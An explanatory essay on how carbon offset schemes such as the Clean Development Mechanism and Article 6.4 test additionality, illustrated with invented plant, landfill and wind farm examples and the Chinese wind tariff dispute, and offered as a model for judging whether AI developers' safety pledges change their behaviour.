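# Additionality tests in carbon offset markets as a model for judging AI restraint

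## What additionality means and why a kept pledge does not show it

An action has additionality, or is additional, if it would not have happened without the incentive or pledge credited with causing it. The idea is central to carbon offsetting, in which a company or country pays for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere and counts that cut against its own emissions. Buyers and sellers trade carbon credits, each of which certifies that a project has reduced or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, relative to a baseline. The baseline is the level of emissions against which the scheme measures the improvement. Offset schemes have spent more than twenty years trying to tell additional cuts from cuts that would have happened anyway. Judging whether a safety pledge changed an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's behaviour poses the same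 kind of problem.

In an invented example, a company builds a power plant that emits 40,000 tonnes a year. The scheme sets the baseline at 100,000 tonnes, on the assumption that an older coal plant would otherwise have supplied the same electricity. The company receives 60,000 credits for the year and sells them. But if the new plant was the cheapest source of power available, and the company would have built it without the credits, emissions would have been 40,000 tonnes anyway and the true saving is zero.

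The official formula does not detect this. UNFCCC's *Decision 17/CP.7* (2001), which sets out the rules that the parties to the UN climate convention agreed for their first large crediting scheme, defines credits as baseline emissions minus actual emissions, adjusted for leakage. Leakage is any measurable change in emissions that the project causes outside its boundary. If the new plant raised emissions elsewhere by 5,000 tonnes, the company would receive 55,000 credits. An inspector can meter the actual emissions but not the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the incentive. The baseline can only be an estimate of the counterfactual, and any error in that estimate carries over to the credits.

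The harm an empty credit does depends on what its buyer does next. In *The Additionality Double Standard*, Salzman and Weisbach (2024) describe a government that caps an industry's emissions at 100 tons and issues 100 permits. A firm in the industry pays a landowner to cut 5 tons and may then emit 5 more tons itself. The industry now emits 105 tons, but the landowner's cut offsets the extra 5, so the net total stays at 100. If the landowner would have made the cut anyway, nothing offsets the extra 5 tons and the cap has failed. The buyer of the invented plant's credits could likewise use them to emit 60,000 tonnes more than it otherwise would. A donor who bought the credits and emitted no more than before would only have wasted money.

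### The crediting cycle

The 2001 rules govern the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that let countries with emission targets meet part of them by buying credits from projects in developing countries. UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle* divides the process into seven steps. The project developer first writes a design document that follows an approved methodology, the rulebook for how one type of project shows additionality and calculates its credits. The host country's government then confirms that participation is voluntary and that the project contributes to sustainable development.

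The third step is validation, in which a private certifier accredited by the UN checks the design document, including the claim that the project is additional. Offset Guide, an explanatory website on carbon credits, describes a desk review, site visits and interviews, and a 30-day period for public comment. The developer chooses the certifier and pays it under contract. If the certifier approves, the file goes to the CDM's ten-member Executive Board for registration. Registration becomes final after eight weeks unless a government involved in the project or at least three board members ask for a review.

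Once the project is running, the developer monitors its emissions. A certifier, normally different from the validator, verifies the figures and certifies the reduction in writing. The board then issues the credits. Here too, a government involved in the project or three board members can request a review, but only within 15 days and only for fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the certifier.

In the voluntary carbon market, companies with no legal duty to buy credits buy them from private standards such as Verra and Gold Standard, which take the place of the UN board. Voluntary standards do not always require validation, and some combine it with verification. Salzman and Weisbach count about 1.7 billion registered credits from 7,466 projects, roughly two fifths of them from forestry and land use and a third from renewable energy.

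The validator and the board judge additionality before the project earns any credits. The verifier later measures the plant's emissions and subtracts them from a baseline calculated by the registered method. A developer may choose a seven-year crediting period, renewable twice if a certifier finds the baseline still valid or updated, or a single ten-year period with no renewal and therefore no such check. A careful verifier can therefore confirm all 40,000 tonnes of the hypothetical plant's emissions each year and still certify 60,000 credits a year that correspond to no saving.

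Buyers and sellers also have little reason to object to credits that are not additional. As Salzman and Weisbach observe, a seller can charge less for what it was going to do anyway, and a buyer who wants to meet a target cheaply may be happy with the lower price. Two CDM rules are meant to counter this. Certifiers must show that they have no real or potential conflict of interest with the project's participants, although those participants hire them. Developers may not claim confidentiality for any information used to determine additionality.

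### Whether the project would have happened, and how much it saved

A credit can be worthless because the project would have happened anyway or because the baseline was too high, and people often confuse the two. In the example above, the company would have built the plant regardless, so all 60,000 credits are worthless. The result would be different if the company had built the plant only because of the credit income, but the electricity it replaced would have come from a cleaner mix of sources, with emissions of 70,000 tonnes rather than 100,000. The project would then be additional, but it would save only 30,000 tonnes, so half of its credits would be worthless.

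In their 2016 study for the European Commission, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues assessed additionality and measurement together. They found that 85% of the projects they covered had a low likelihood of producing reductions that were both additional and correctly measured, so that figure is not the share of projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

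The question of whether the project would have happened is easy to misstate. Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* objects to the common statement that a project is additional if emissions are lower than they would have been "in the absence of the project". Without the invented plant, the old coal plant would run in its place and emissions would be higher, so any project cleaner than what it replaces would pass. The correct comparison is with what would happen if the company were still free to build the plant but received no income from credits. The 2001 rules make this mistake easy because they define the baseline as the emissions that would occur without the proposed project.

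UNFCCC's later *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality* closes the gap. It requires CDM developers to list the realistic alternatives to their project, including the same project carried out without CDM registration. They then strike out alternatives that break enforced laws or face barriers such as a lack of skilled labour. If the unregistered version is the only one left, the project is not additional.

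Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *How do you explain additionality?* treats additionality as a question of cause and effect, with the incentive as the supposed cause. If a project is identical to its own baseline, the incentive had no effect. For the same reason, Offset Guide objects to treating "financial additionality" and "regulatory additionality" as distinct properties. An applicant's finances and legal duties are different kinds of evidence about whether the incentive changed the decision.

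### Keeping a promise and changing course

AI developers and governments made many safety pledges between 2023 and 2026. Checking whether a developer kept its pledge is a test of compliance, because it compares what the developer did with what it promised. To test additionality, we compare what the developer did with its planned practice, the safety measures it would have taken without the pledge.

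The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose two developers were each already planning two weeks of outside safety testing before releasing a model. The first promises two weeks and delivers them, so it keeps its promise without changing what it does. The second promises twelve weeks and delivers only six, which breaks its promise but is still four weeks more testing than it would otherwise have done. Ranking them by promises kept would put them in the wrong order, at least if the aim was to find out which had shown restraint, in the sense of delaying, limiting or making safer an AI activity at some sacrifice to oneself.

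Political scientists met this problem in the study of treaties. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had observed that states mostly comply with international agreements even though enforcement is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to make and seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. They therefore measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain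 more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need heavier punishment to hold. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If most treaties are shallow, we should expect high compliance with little enforcement, and that compliance does not show how states would treat a demanding agreement.

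Their historical cases support this unevenly. SALT II, the second American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. The later START agreement fits less well, because it cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system, whose past conduct supplies the baseline, no longer existed by then, so the cuts may be less deep than they look. They may well be right, but their answer also shows how much a verdict of "shallow" depends on the choice of baseline. An analyst who picks the baseline after seeing the result can make almost any agreement look empty, and Downs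 and colleagues concede that their own two candidates, the status quo at signing and the trend of the preceding years, are crude.

A good compliance record alone does not show that a promise was hollow, either. A state that gave up a great deal and honoured its word would have the same clean record as one that gave up nothing.

Applying this to AI is an argument by analogy, since none of these works deals with AI and there seems to be no published additionality test for AI pledges. The most obvious difference is that nobody issues tradable credits for AI restraint. There is no registry and no unit comparable to a tonne, and no buyer acquires a right to do more of something harmful. But additionality can matter even without credits. Salzman and Weisbach argue that governments face the same problem whenever they subsidise an activity, and that it escapes notice because people call it poor targeting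 or windfall profit.

A reputation for restraint may bring an AI developer public trust, lighter regulation, or similar restraint from rivals. Suppose a legislature drops a proposed testing requirement because developers have pledged to test. If the pledge covers only testing they already planned, the public has given up the rule and received nothing for it, like the government whose cap of 100 tons let through 105. Similarly, a rival gains nothing in exchange if it delays its own model in response to a pause that technical faults would have forced anyway. An empty pledge does much less damage when nobody concedes anything in return.

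The CDM rules allow a baseline in which emissions rise above their current level, because business as usual, the course expected under existing plans, laws and prices, can get worse. A developer's planned practice can get worse too, so a promise only to keep its present tests still changes something if commercial pressure would otherwise have led the developer to drop them next year. Showing that a company already did what it promised therefore does not prove that the pledge changed nothing. The baseline has to cover the whole period of the pledge, and the company holds most of the best evidence for it, namely its own plans and forecasts.

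## Was it already planned, and was it already required by law?

Before anyone models a project's finances, two checks can rule out the claim that carbon credits caused it. If a company committed itself to the project before it considered credits, the credits cannot have caused that decision. If an enforced law left the company no other choice, the law caused it. Both checks are much better at rejecting a claim than at confirming one. They rely mostly on dates and documents, so they take little work, and the same would be true for claims of AI restraint.

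### Dating the decision

The CDM requires developers to prove that they considered credit income before deciding to start a project, a rule known as prior consideration. The rule matters most when a developer builds first and applies for registration later. Cames and colleagues trace it to 2004, when the CDM's first additionality tool asked for such proof from projects whose crediting period began before registration. Developers had to use documents, preferably official or legal ones, that were available to outsiders by the time the project started. The rule did not apply to all projects until 2007.

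The start date is therefore crucial. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)'s *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) defines it as the earliest date on which implementation, construction or "real action" begins. Developers have a reason to prefer a later date, such as the day a plant opens, because it makes it easier to show that they considered credits beforehand. Certifiers sometimes missed simple timing errors. *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* (2007), a study by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, reports that certifiers approved a number of projects that had started before 2000, which the CDM did not allow. The Executive Board then rejected them.

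The CDM Executive Board's *Guidelines on the Demonstration and Assessment of Prior Consideration of the CDM* (2011) set two conditions for projects that started before 2 August 2008 and before their design documents were open to public comment. First, the developer must show that it knew of the CDM before the start date and that the CDM's benefits were "a decisive factor" in going ahead. Minutes of the company's board meetings can support this. Second, the developer must show that it kept pursuing CDM status while it carried out the project. Contracts with CDM consultants, draft design documents, letters of intent to sell credits and negotiations with a certifier all count. Letters and emails count only after the certifier has confirmed they are authentic, for instance through interviews.

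The certifier assesses the second condition by the gap between documents in the record. If the gap is less than two years, the certifier must accept that the developer kept pursuing registration. If it is more than three years, the certifier must reject the claim, and between two and three years it uses its judgment. A company with board minutes from March 2005 and a consultant's contract from June 2006 would pass. It would fail if the next document after the minutes were from May 2008.

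Much of this evidence is weak because it sits in the company's own files. A company could backdate the minutes of a directors' meeting, for example, because nobody outside the company need have seen them at the time. Öko-Institut examined 93 registered projects and found that about a third had sought credit retroactively. Only 55% of those stated in their design documents that the developer had considered the CDM when it decided to proceed, and only 36% supplied evidence, yet all of them had passed validation.

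Öko-Institut also mentions reports of back-dated documents, though it does not estimate how many there were. BusinessGreen's *CDM carbon offset applicants accused of "falsifying documents"* reports that the market analyst Point Carbon said companies were falsifying documents to get projects certified. These reports make forgery a reasonable worry but don't show how common it was. There is much stronger evidence that certifiers passed projects without the required documents.

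The Indian newspaper DNA reported that the researcher Barbara Haya had examined 80 Indian wind and hydropower projects with CDM status and found that 76 had started well before their developers began to apply for it. The newspaper concluded that these projects were not additional, but the dates alone don't show this, because a developer can count on credit income and begin building before filing any papers. The newspaper's evidence about one project, a 412-megawatt hydropower plant at Rampur, is more specific. The company signed a deal with the state government in October 2004, and in June 2005 it sent the electricity authorities details of the plant's costs and income that did not mention credits. This is only suggestive, since a company might leave uncertain income out of such a submission.

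### Why notices replaced minutes

For projects that start on or after 2 August 2008, the developer must notify the host country's CDM authority and the UN climate secretariat in writing within six months of the start. The developer reports that the project has begun, states its intention to seek CDM status, and gives the project's exact location and a brief description. It doesn't need to send this notice if it has already published the design document for comment or proposed a new methodology for the project. The certifier asks the secretariat to confirm that the notice arrived. If it did not, the certifier must conclude that the developer had not seriously considered the CDM. A developer that has still not published a design document must report its progress every two years.

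A revision in July 2009 added a standard form and a public list of notices. Notices have an advantage over minutes because someone other than the applicant now holds the dated record. A company cannot add a notice to the secretariat's files three years later, and the certifier no longer has to decide whether an old email is genuine. Cames and colleagues judge the new approach more objective for this reason and see no evident flaw in its general design.

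The host country's authority does not have to judge the claim either. That may be an advantage, because an authority can record when a letter arrived even if it never tests a developer's reasons. According to a leaked American consular cable of July 2008, quoted in The Hindu, R.K. Sethi publicly admitted that India's authority took the project developer "at his word" on additionality. Sethi was the authority's member secretary and at that time also chaired the CDM Executive Board.

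### What a notice cannot show

The move to notices also narrowed what a developer had to prove. Under the guidelines for older projects, developers must show that the CDM was a decisive factor, but a certifier may be unable to confirm such a claim when it appears in minutes. A notice is easy to confirm, but it shows only that, by a certain date, the developer intended to apply for credits. As Cames and colleagues point out, a developer that would have built the project anyway (a free rider) can send a notice as easily as any other. The rule excludes developers that never considered the CDM, but it doesn't test whether the rest needed it.

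This rule may improve the pool of projects only slightly. Suppose 100 projects apply, of which 40 are additional. All 40 send their notices on time, and so do 50 of the other 60, because their owners have competent advisers. The rule removes ten non-additional projects, which raises the additional share from 40% to about 44% (40 out of 90). The rule is still worth having because it adds almost no burden, but passing it should barely change anyone's opinion of a project.

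The six-month window weakens the rule further. A company could decide on a project without considering credits, start construction in January, hear about the CDM in April and send its notice in June. Cames and colleagues call the window "quite generous" and recommend reducing it to at most 30 days. They also found a gap in the rules for planting forests. A developer could add planting begun at any time after 1 January 2000 to a programme that registers many small projects together, without showing prior consideration.

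Some cases would remain unresolved even if developers were completely honest about their motives. Öko-Institut describes a wind developer who will do whatever it takes to finance a project. He uses credits if they are available and otherwise tries to get development aid. He has certainly considered the credits, but they are decisive only if the aid would not have come through, which nobody can observe. In another of its examples, a company with poor credit can build a gas-fired power station only with help from the CDM. Credits are decisive for that company, but gas plants are generally profitable in its market, so a competitor might have built one at the same site or nearby. The project is then additional for the company, but the emission reductions may have happened anyway.

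The International Emissions Trading Association, an industry body, complained that proving intent was "an almost impossible task" except in rare cases. Öko-Institut quotes the complaint and largely accepts it. This difficulty is a good reason to treat prior consideration as a first filter and to look elsewhere for evidence of cause. The Article 6.4 mechanism, the Paris Agreement's successor to the CDM, still requires prior consideration, but sets out the requirement in separate documents from its standard for demonstrating additionality.

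### What the law already requires

In the legal test, a CDM developer removes unlawful alternatives from its list, and the project fails if it is the only option left. The purpose of the law does not matter, so a rule against local air pollution counts as much as one about greenhouse gases. Policies without legal force do not count at this step. Subsidies, which favour a technology without requiring it, raise a separate problem.

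A developer that never lists the alternatives to its project cannot apply the test. In Öko-Institut's sample, developers systematically identified alternatives for only 57% of projects. The simplified procedure for small projects did not require this step, but some developers of large projects also skipped it even though their methodologies required it. Registration therefore did not guarantee that anyone had made the comparison, though it does not follow that the other 43% of projects were doing what the law already required.

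Verra, Gold Standard and the Climate Action Reserve, a North American registry, apply the same idea in the voluntary market. They usually call it a legal requirement test or a regulatory surplus test. Regulatory surplus is the part of an action that goes beyond what the law requires.

UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies* (2026), the Article 6.4 standard on additionality, counts court orders, permit conditions and consent agreements as legal requirements, alongside statutes. In a consent agreement, a company promises the government some action to avoid being taken to court. The developer must also look for indirect requirements. A law might require the project's technology without naming it, by setting a performance standard that forces its use or by banning every alternative.

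### A landfill with and without a legal duty

Landfill gas shows how much the legal test can change. Rotting waste gives off methane, which a landfill operator can let escape, burn in a flare or use to generate energy. Burning turns the methane into carbon dioxide, a much weaker greenhouse gas.

A hypothetical landfill emits methane with the same warming effect as 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The site is too small to generate electricity. The operator installs a flare that burns 60% of the gas, the most its equipment can collect, so emissions fall to 40,000 tonnes. For simplicity, the baseline is the cheapest alternative that passes the legal test, and the project passes every other test.

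With no law on landfill gas, the cheapest alternative is to let all of it escape, and the operator earns 60,000 credits a year. If an enforced law requires landfills to burn 25% of their gas, the operator can no longer let it all escape, so the baseline falls to 75,000 tonnes and the same flare earns 35,000 credits. The project can still be additional because the law did not require a flare this large, but it earns nothing for the burning that the law already required. If the law requires 60%, the project is the only lawful alternative and earns nothing, although the flare burns as much gas as before.

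### Laws that nobody enforces

A project required by law may still count as additional if landfills ignore that law. Under the Clean Development Mechanism's tool, a developer may keep an unlawful alternative on its list by showing that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law and that noncompliance is widespread in the country. The evidence must come from current practice where the law applies. In the voluntary market, Verra's definition of regulatory surplus has made a similar allowance for developing countries.

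The table below gives the invented landfill's annual credits under this exception, and under the opposite rule, which presumes that every law is enforced.

| Share of gas the law says landfills must burn | What most landfills do | Credits with the exception | Credits if the law is presumed enforced |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | No duty to obey | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 25% | Obey | 35,000 | 35,000 |
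| 25% | Ignore the law | 60,000 | 35,000 |
| 60% | Obey | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Ignore the law | 60,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the operator earns 60,000 credits for doing what the law already required. There is a serious argument for this seemingly absurd result. Additionality concerns what would have happened without the credits, and a law that everyone ignores does not change that. A flare without a generator costs money and earns nothing apart from credits. Cames and colleagues observe that projects with no other income have little reason to go ahead unless an enforced policy mandates them. They rate landfill gas projects as highly likely to be additional, and name landfill flaring as something operators might stop if the CDM income ended. If this landfill would have let its gas escape without the credits, its 60,000 credits represent a real cut in emissions.

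But the exception uses a finding about the whole country to decide what one landfill would have done. Suppose that three in ten landfills obey the 60% rule. Noncompliance is widespread, so the exception plausibly applies (the tool sets no percentage). A typical new landfill would still have a 30% chance of installing the flare anyway, so its expected saving is 70% of 60,000, or 42,000 tonnes. Crediting the full 60,000 under the exception is therefore 18,000 tonnes too many, and crediting nothing under the presumption of enforcement is 42,000 too few.

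The exception produces the smaller error here, but the two errors do different kinds of harm. If buyers use credits to emit more, the 18,000 excess credits raise total emissions by 18,000 tonnes. Refusing the credits does not raise emissions in the same way, because buyers must then make their own cuts or find other credits, probably at a higher price. Öko-Institut calls additional projects that fail the criteria "lost opportunities". In a capped market, that loss is mainly financial. But if a donor wanted to pay for the flare without emitting more, refusing the credits would lose a real reduction.

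The exception also discourages governments from enforcing the law, because landfills that earn credits while it goes unenforced would lose that income. In the last row of the table, the income from 60,000 credits a year would depend on the law remaining unenforced. Enforcement can also improve after registration, but a CDM baseline may go unreviewed for years.

The Article 6.4 rules take the opposite approach. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* (2025) requires business as usual to include policies already active or due to take effect during the crediting period. It adds that all legal requirements "shall be deemed to be enforced while recognizing that regulatory environments vary", but does not explain whether the last phrase could justify an exception. Developers must also recalculate business as usual for each calendar year, so a new law would enter the baseline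 much sooner than under the CDM. The additionality standard does not repeat the presumption of enforcement, but it requires developers to confirm that the activity is not legally required, directly or indirectly.

Presuming that laws are enforced could discourage governments from passing strict ones, because a government that does so before it can afford inspectors may lose credits it would have kept without the law. Both Article 6.4 standards partly address this by exempting laws that refer to the mechanism, or formally incorporate it, as a way to implement them. A government could therefore require landfills to burn their gas and write into the law that credits will help pay for it. The exemption would not help a landfill under an older law that never mentions credits, even if nobody has ever enforced that law.

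## How national policies count in the baseline

A law can make a project compulsory, but many climate policies only make it cheaper or more profitable. For example, a government may guarantee a high price for wind power and leave companies free to build what they like. Whoever sets a baseline must decide whether to count such policies. They affect what would happen without the credits, which is a reason to count them. But counting a new policy can reduce a country's credit income, and a government that foresees this may decide against the policy.

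Suppose a country's power stations would emit 100 million tonnes a year without any climate policy. A subsidy for wind power would cut this to 80 million, and further projects would bring it down to 70 million. If the baseline includes the subsidy, the country earns 10 million credits. If it could reach 70 million through credited projects alone, it would earn 30 million, so the government has a reason not to introduce the subsidy. Leaving the subsidy out of the baseline removes that reason, but then 20 million of the 30 million credits pay for cuts that the subsidy achieves anyway. *Overcoming imperfections* (Morse and He, 2010) calls this the "offsetters' paradox" and argues that it arises in nearly every scheme based on additionality. An AI developer whose early safety measures raised its baseline would face the same disincentive.

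### The E+ and E- rules

The CDM Executive Board tried to solve the problem with cut-off dates. Its *Clarifications on the consideration of national and/or sectoral policies and circumstances* distinguishes between E+ and E- policies. E+ policies, such as coal subsidies, favour technologies or fuels with higher emissions, while E- policies, such as wind subsidies, favour those with lower emissions.

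An E+ policy counts in the baseline only if the government implemented it before 11 December 1997, when countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol. The developer must calculate the baseline as if any later E+ policy did not exist. Otherwise a government could subsidise coal in 2005 and earn credits whenever a company built something cleaner than the coal plant the subsidy had made attractive.

The cut-off for E- policies is 11 November 2001, when countries adopted the CDM's detailed rules. Policies implemented since then "need not be taken into account", so that a government can introduce a wind subsidy without losing credits. Developers can therefore choose whether to count these policies, which they cannot do with E+ policies. A wind developer will nearly always ignore a wind subsidy, because its project then looks less profitable and more in need of credits.

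The cutoff dates are imprecise because the documents describe them differently. The Board's annex refers to when a government "implemented" a policy. *The application of E+/E- policies in the assessment of additionality*, a working paper that the UN climate secretariat prepared for a 2010 meeting of the CDM Executive Board, refers to when a government "adopted" an E- policy. A subsidy passed in October 2001 and first paid in 2002 could therefore fall on either side of the cutoff.

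### A wind farm with and without its tariff

In another invented example, a wind farm must earn 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to give investors the return they require, but the ordinary price of electricity is 7 cents. In 2006 the government introduces a feed-in tariff, which guarantees renewable power a price of 11 cents. Credits would add 1 cent. The farm would replace fossil-fuel power that emits 80,000 tonnes a year.

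If the test counts the tariff, the farm earns 11 cents without credits and would go ahead anyway, so it is not additional and receives no credits. Under the E- rule, the developer can ignore the tariff and use the ordinary price of 7 cents. The farm then appears to lose money, so it passes the test and earns 80,000 credits a year. If the government had introduced the same tariff in 2000, the developer would have to count it and the farm would fail.

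Credits were not the reason anyone built this farm. Without the tariff, they would have raised its income only to 8 cents, below the required 10. If the tariff were 9.5 cents, credits would lift the farm's income from just below 10 cents to just above it. But that farm would pass even if the test counted the tariff. Ignoring a subsidy changes the verdict only for farms that the subsidy has already made profitable, and those farms don't need credits.

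The E- rule therefore does not help identify additional projects. It can be defended only by its effect on governments, and that defence weakens as more projects sell credits. Suppose the 11-cent tariff leads companies to build ten identical farms, which together save 800,000 tonnes a year. Three of them sell 240,000 credits to buyers who emit that much more, so the net saving is 560,000 tonnes. If the tariff counted in the baseline, none of the farms would earn credits and all 800,000 tonnes would be saved, provided the government still introduced the tariff. Even if the E- rule made the tariff certain, it would save more on average only if the government had less than a 70% chance of introducing the tariff without the rule. If all ten farms sold credits, the buyers' extra emissions would cancel the whole saving, so the rule could never save more.

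The figure of three farms in ten is close to China's. He and Morse (2010) report that 32% of the country's wind capacity had CDM registration at the end of 2009.

### The dispute over Chinese wind farms

China was the CDM's largest market, and investors considered its wind farms a particularly safe source of credits. Developers typically argued that a farm's rate of return without credits would fall below 8%, a benchmark from official guidance of 2002. The return depended mainly on the tariff, the price that a government agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, set for the farm's power. Morse and He calculated that an average tariff increase of 11.35% would have made the farms non-additional. The average tariff was 0.54 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so this increase would have raised it to about 0.61 yuan. The agency could therefore decide whether a farm qualified for credits by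 changing its tariff by a few hundredths of a yuan.

In 2009 the Board noticed that tariffs in some provinces had been falling. According to *Making Carbon Offsets Work in the Developing World*, a summary of the two researchers' report for Stanford University, the Board was concerned that China might be lowering tariffs so that its wind farms would pass the test and foreign buyers would help pay for them. Lex de Jonge, a former head of the Board, said the Board did not know whether this was why tariffs had fallen and had asked developers for more information.

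The Board then rejected ten Chinese wind projects at a meeting shortly before the Copenhagen climate conference. At a meeting in 2010 it registered two others after clarification and rejected six more. These figures come from He and Morse, but they don't match the total of 14 rejections that He and Morse also give. The International Emissions Trading Association complained that the Board should have put its questions to the Chinese government. The objection was reasonable, because the developers could not prove why the government had chosen its tariffs.

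He and Morse examined the design documents of all 143 Chinese wind projects registered by the end of 2009. Most tariffs were between 0.4 and 0.8 yuan, with no clear downward trend. Wind farms received about 1.5 times the average price paid to power producers, and total government subsidies for wind rose from 314 million yuan in 2005 to 2.38 billion in 2008. He and Morse acknowledge that China had an incentive to keep tariffs low, but conclude that the available evidence does not suggest it did so to obtain credits.

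The tariff data support that conclusion only weakly. The sample contains only registered projects, so it leaves out those the Board rejected because of their tariffs, and it would also miss farms whose tariffs were too high for them to pass the additionality test. The national range could stay stable despite cuts in particular provinces, which the Board said it had seen. Even a steady tariff would not show that credits had no effect on it, because the government might have raised it if credits had not been available.

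He and Morse also argue that credits were too small to influence policy, since they brought in 1 billion yuan in 2009 while total investment in Chinese wind power was 130 billion. But this compares one year of credit income with the cost of building farms that will run for many years. The 1 billion yuan equals about two fifths of the subsidies the government paid in 2008, a more relevant comparison for an agency deciding how much to pay. If credits were too small to matter, it would also be hard to believe that they decided whether wind farms were built. China's government, however, said that the wind industry would have grown more slowly without the CDM.

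### Why the rule did not settle the dispute

The Board could not decide whether China's wind tariffs were an E- policy introduced after 2001. If they were, developers could have ignored them under the E- rule, and the investigation might have been unnecessary. Morse and He point out that ignoring the subsidies would have practically guaranteed approval for every Chinese wind farm. In a 2010 working paper, the secretariat put the question directly to the Board and warned that the size of the subsidy in a feed-in tariff is hard to estimate, because it depends on the future cost of fossil-fuel power.

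A later draft, the CDM Executive Board's *Guidelines on the treatment of national and sectoral policies*, proposed treating an increase in a renewable tariff as an E- policy and a decrease as an E+ policy. If a government had cut its tariff since December 1997, the developer would have to recalculate the farm's income as if the 1997 policy were still in force. A government would then gain nothing by cutting tariffs to make projects eligible.

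This would have been difficult to apply in China. Between 1994 and 2003, wind farms and grid operators agreed on prices in individual contracts, which covered costs plus a reasonable profit. The resulting tariffs ranged from 0.38 to 1.2 yuan, according to He and Morse. A developer in 2010 would have had to estimate what such a contract would pay for a modern wind farm, and could probably have justified a price on either side of the threshold. The draft would also have applied the cut-off dates to the legal test, so a project could apparently have passed even if a recent climate law required it.

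Morse and He consider the rule unsuitable for countries where the state controls power prices. They write in their full report, quoted in Probe International's *The offsetters paradox* (2010), that "the CDM validation process might as well move from Bonn to Beijing". Some state-owned companies made the problem worse by bidding below market prices to win wind contracts and meet government quotas, so even tariffs set by competitive tender did not show what a commercial investor would have needed.

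As an interim measure, He and Morse suggest taking the benchmark from independent power producers, which behave more like ordinary businesses. But these firms supplied only about 10% of the market, and the government still had to approve their tariffs. In the long run, He and Morse want crediting rules that don't depend on domestic regulators, but they admit that any such scheme would still either discourage new policies or pay for what those policies achieve.

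### Did governments delay regulation to keep credits?

There is little evidence that governments have postponed or abandoned laws to protect their credit income. The Chinese dispute concerned the level of a subsidy, and He and Morse identify no such law in either of their 2010 articles. They infer the danger from the incentive, but insist that the incentive doesn't prove governments acted on it.

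China's wind subsidies grew more than sevenfold in the three years to 2008, so the prospect of losing credits did not stop it from supporting wind power. The E- rule may have reassured the government, but it is equally possible that the government cared much more about energy supply and industrial growth than about credits. To decide between these explanations, one would need to know how large the subsidies would have been without the CDM.

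### The Paris Agreement's rule

The Article 6.4 mechanism drops the E- rule. UNFCCC's additionality standard requires developers to consider laws, subsidies, taxes and fees, regardless of when they were adopted. Developers must also consider targets for a sector if the government has policies to achieve them, but not a general national emissions goal. The farm with the 11-cent tariff would therefore be unlikely to earn credits.

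The standard also covers support schemes with a fixed target. A government might hold an auction for exactly 1,000 megawatts of wind power. If one farm withdrew, another bidder would take its place and emissions would stay the same, so the first farm's credits would represent no reduction, even if that farm needed the credits to be profitable.

The baseline standard's exemption for laws that mention the mechanism also covers subsidies and other policies. A mention is better evidence than a date, because it shows that the government at least had credits in mind. But a single reference in the text may be enough, and any government that wants to protect its credit income can add one. In July 2026 the UNFCCC published a draft revision of the standard that keeps this exemption.

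### Crediting the policy itself

If credits can persuade a government to adopt a policy, crediting the policy itself might be simpler than crediting the projects it supports. Both Article 6.4 standards currently cover only individual projects but allow for a later extension to policies. In the voluntary market, Gold Standard's *Determining Additionality of a Policy* (2024) sets out a pilot procedure for mandates, incentives and "corrective legislation".

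The first step excludes policies that only repeat what existing or firmly scheduled rules require. A policy can still pass if it makes a scheduled rule take effect earlier by removing obstacles to it. The analysis must include recently withdrawn policies, so a government cannot abolish a sales tax on fuel, replace it with a similar carbon tax and claim credit for the change.

In the second step, the government must show that the policy goes beyond its unconditional pledge under the Paris Agreement, which covers what it has promised to deliver without outside support. The third step is to check that the policy fits the agreement's temperature goal and is not on recognised lists of excluded activities.

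The fourth step is to test whether the activities the policy supports, such as individual wind farms, would be profitable without income from credits. Mandates don't need the full investment analysis. For household equipment, the tool allows a default payback threshold of five years. If the activities are profitable, the fifth step requires evidence of another barrier, such as lobbying by polluting industries. The sixth step rules out policies whose activities are already widespread in the country, using a threshold of 10%.

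Under this procedure, the financial analysis must include all income associated with the policy, which presumably includes the 11-cent tariff itself. The farms are then profitable without credits, so the government has to rely on the barrier test. Oddly, a weaker tariff of 9.5 cents would avoid that test because it would leave the farms unprofitable, although without credits it would not lead anyone to build them.

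The tool also never requires a government to show that it would have rejected the policy without credit income. The barrier test comes closest, but it requires the government to show only that the policy overcomes the barrier. A finance ministry that had privately decided on a carbon tax to raise revenue could pass the first two steps if it had not yet scheduled the tax or included it in its climate pledge. The second step also gives governments a reason to keep their unconditional pledges modest, since anything they pledge unconditionally can no longer earn credits.

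## The investment test

A company might build a project for profit even when no law requires it. CDM developers therefore usually have to show either that the project would have been a poor investment without credits or that it faced some other barrier. Cames and colleagues report that more than three quarters of all projects use investment analysis. The share is over 90% among renewable energy projects.

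The certifier checks a forecast of the project's costs and income, excluding income from credits. If the project looks financially worse than an alternative, or would earn less than investors normally require, the certifier accepts that the company would not have gone ahead without the credits.

### Three versions of the test

The Clean Development Mechanism's additionality tool offers three methods. One of them, simple cost analysis, is for projects that earn nothing apart from credits. The developer lists the costs of the project and its alternatives and shows that at least one alternative is cheaper. The flare at the invented landfill passes easily, because letting the gas escape costs nothing. The developer gains little by exaggerating the flare's cost, since any cost above zero is enough to pass.

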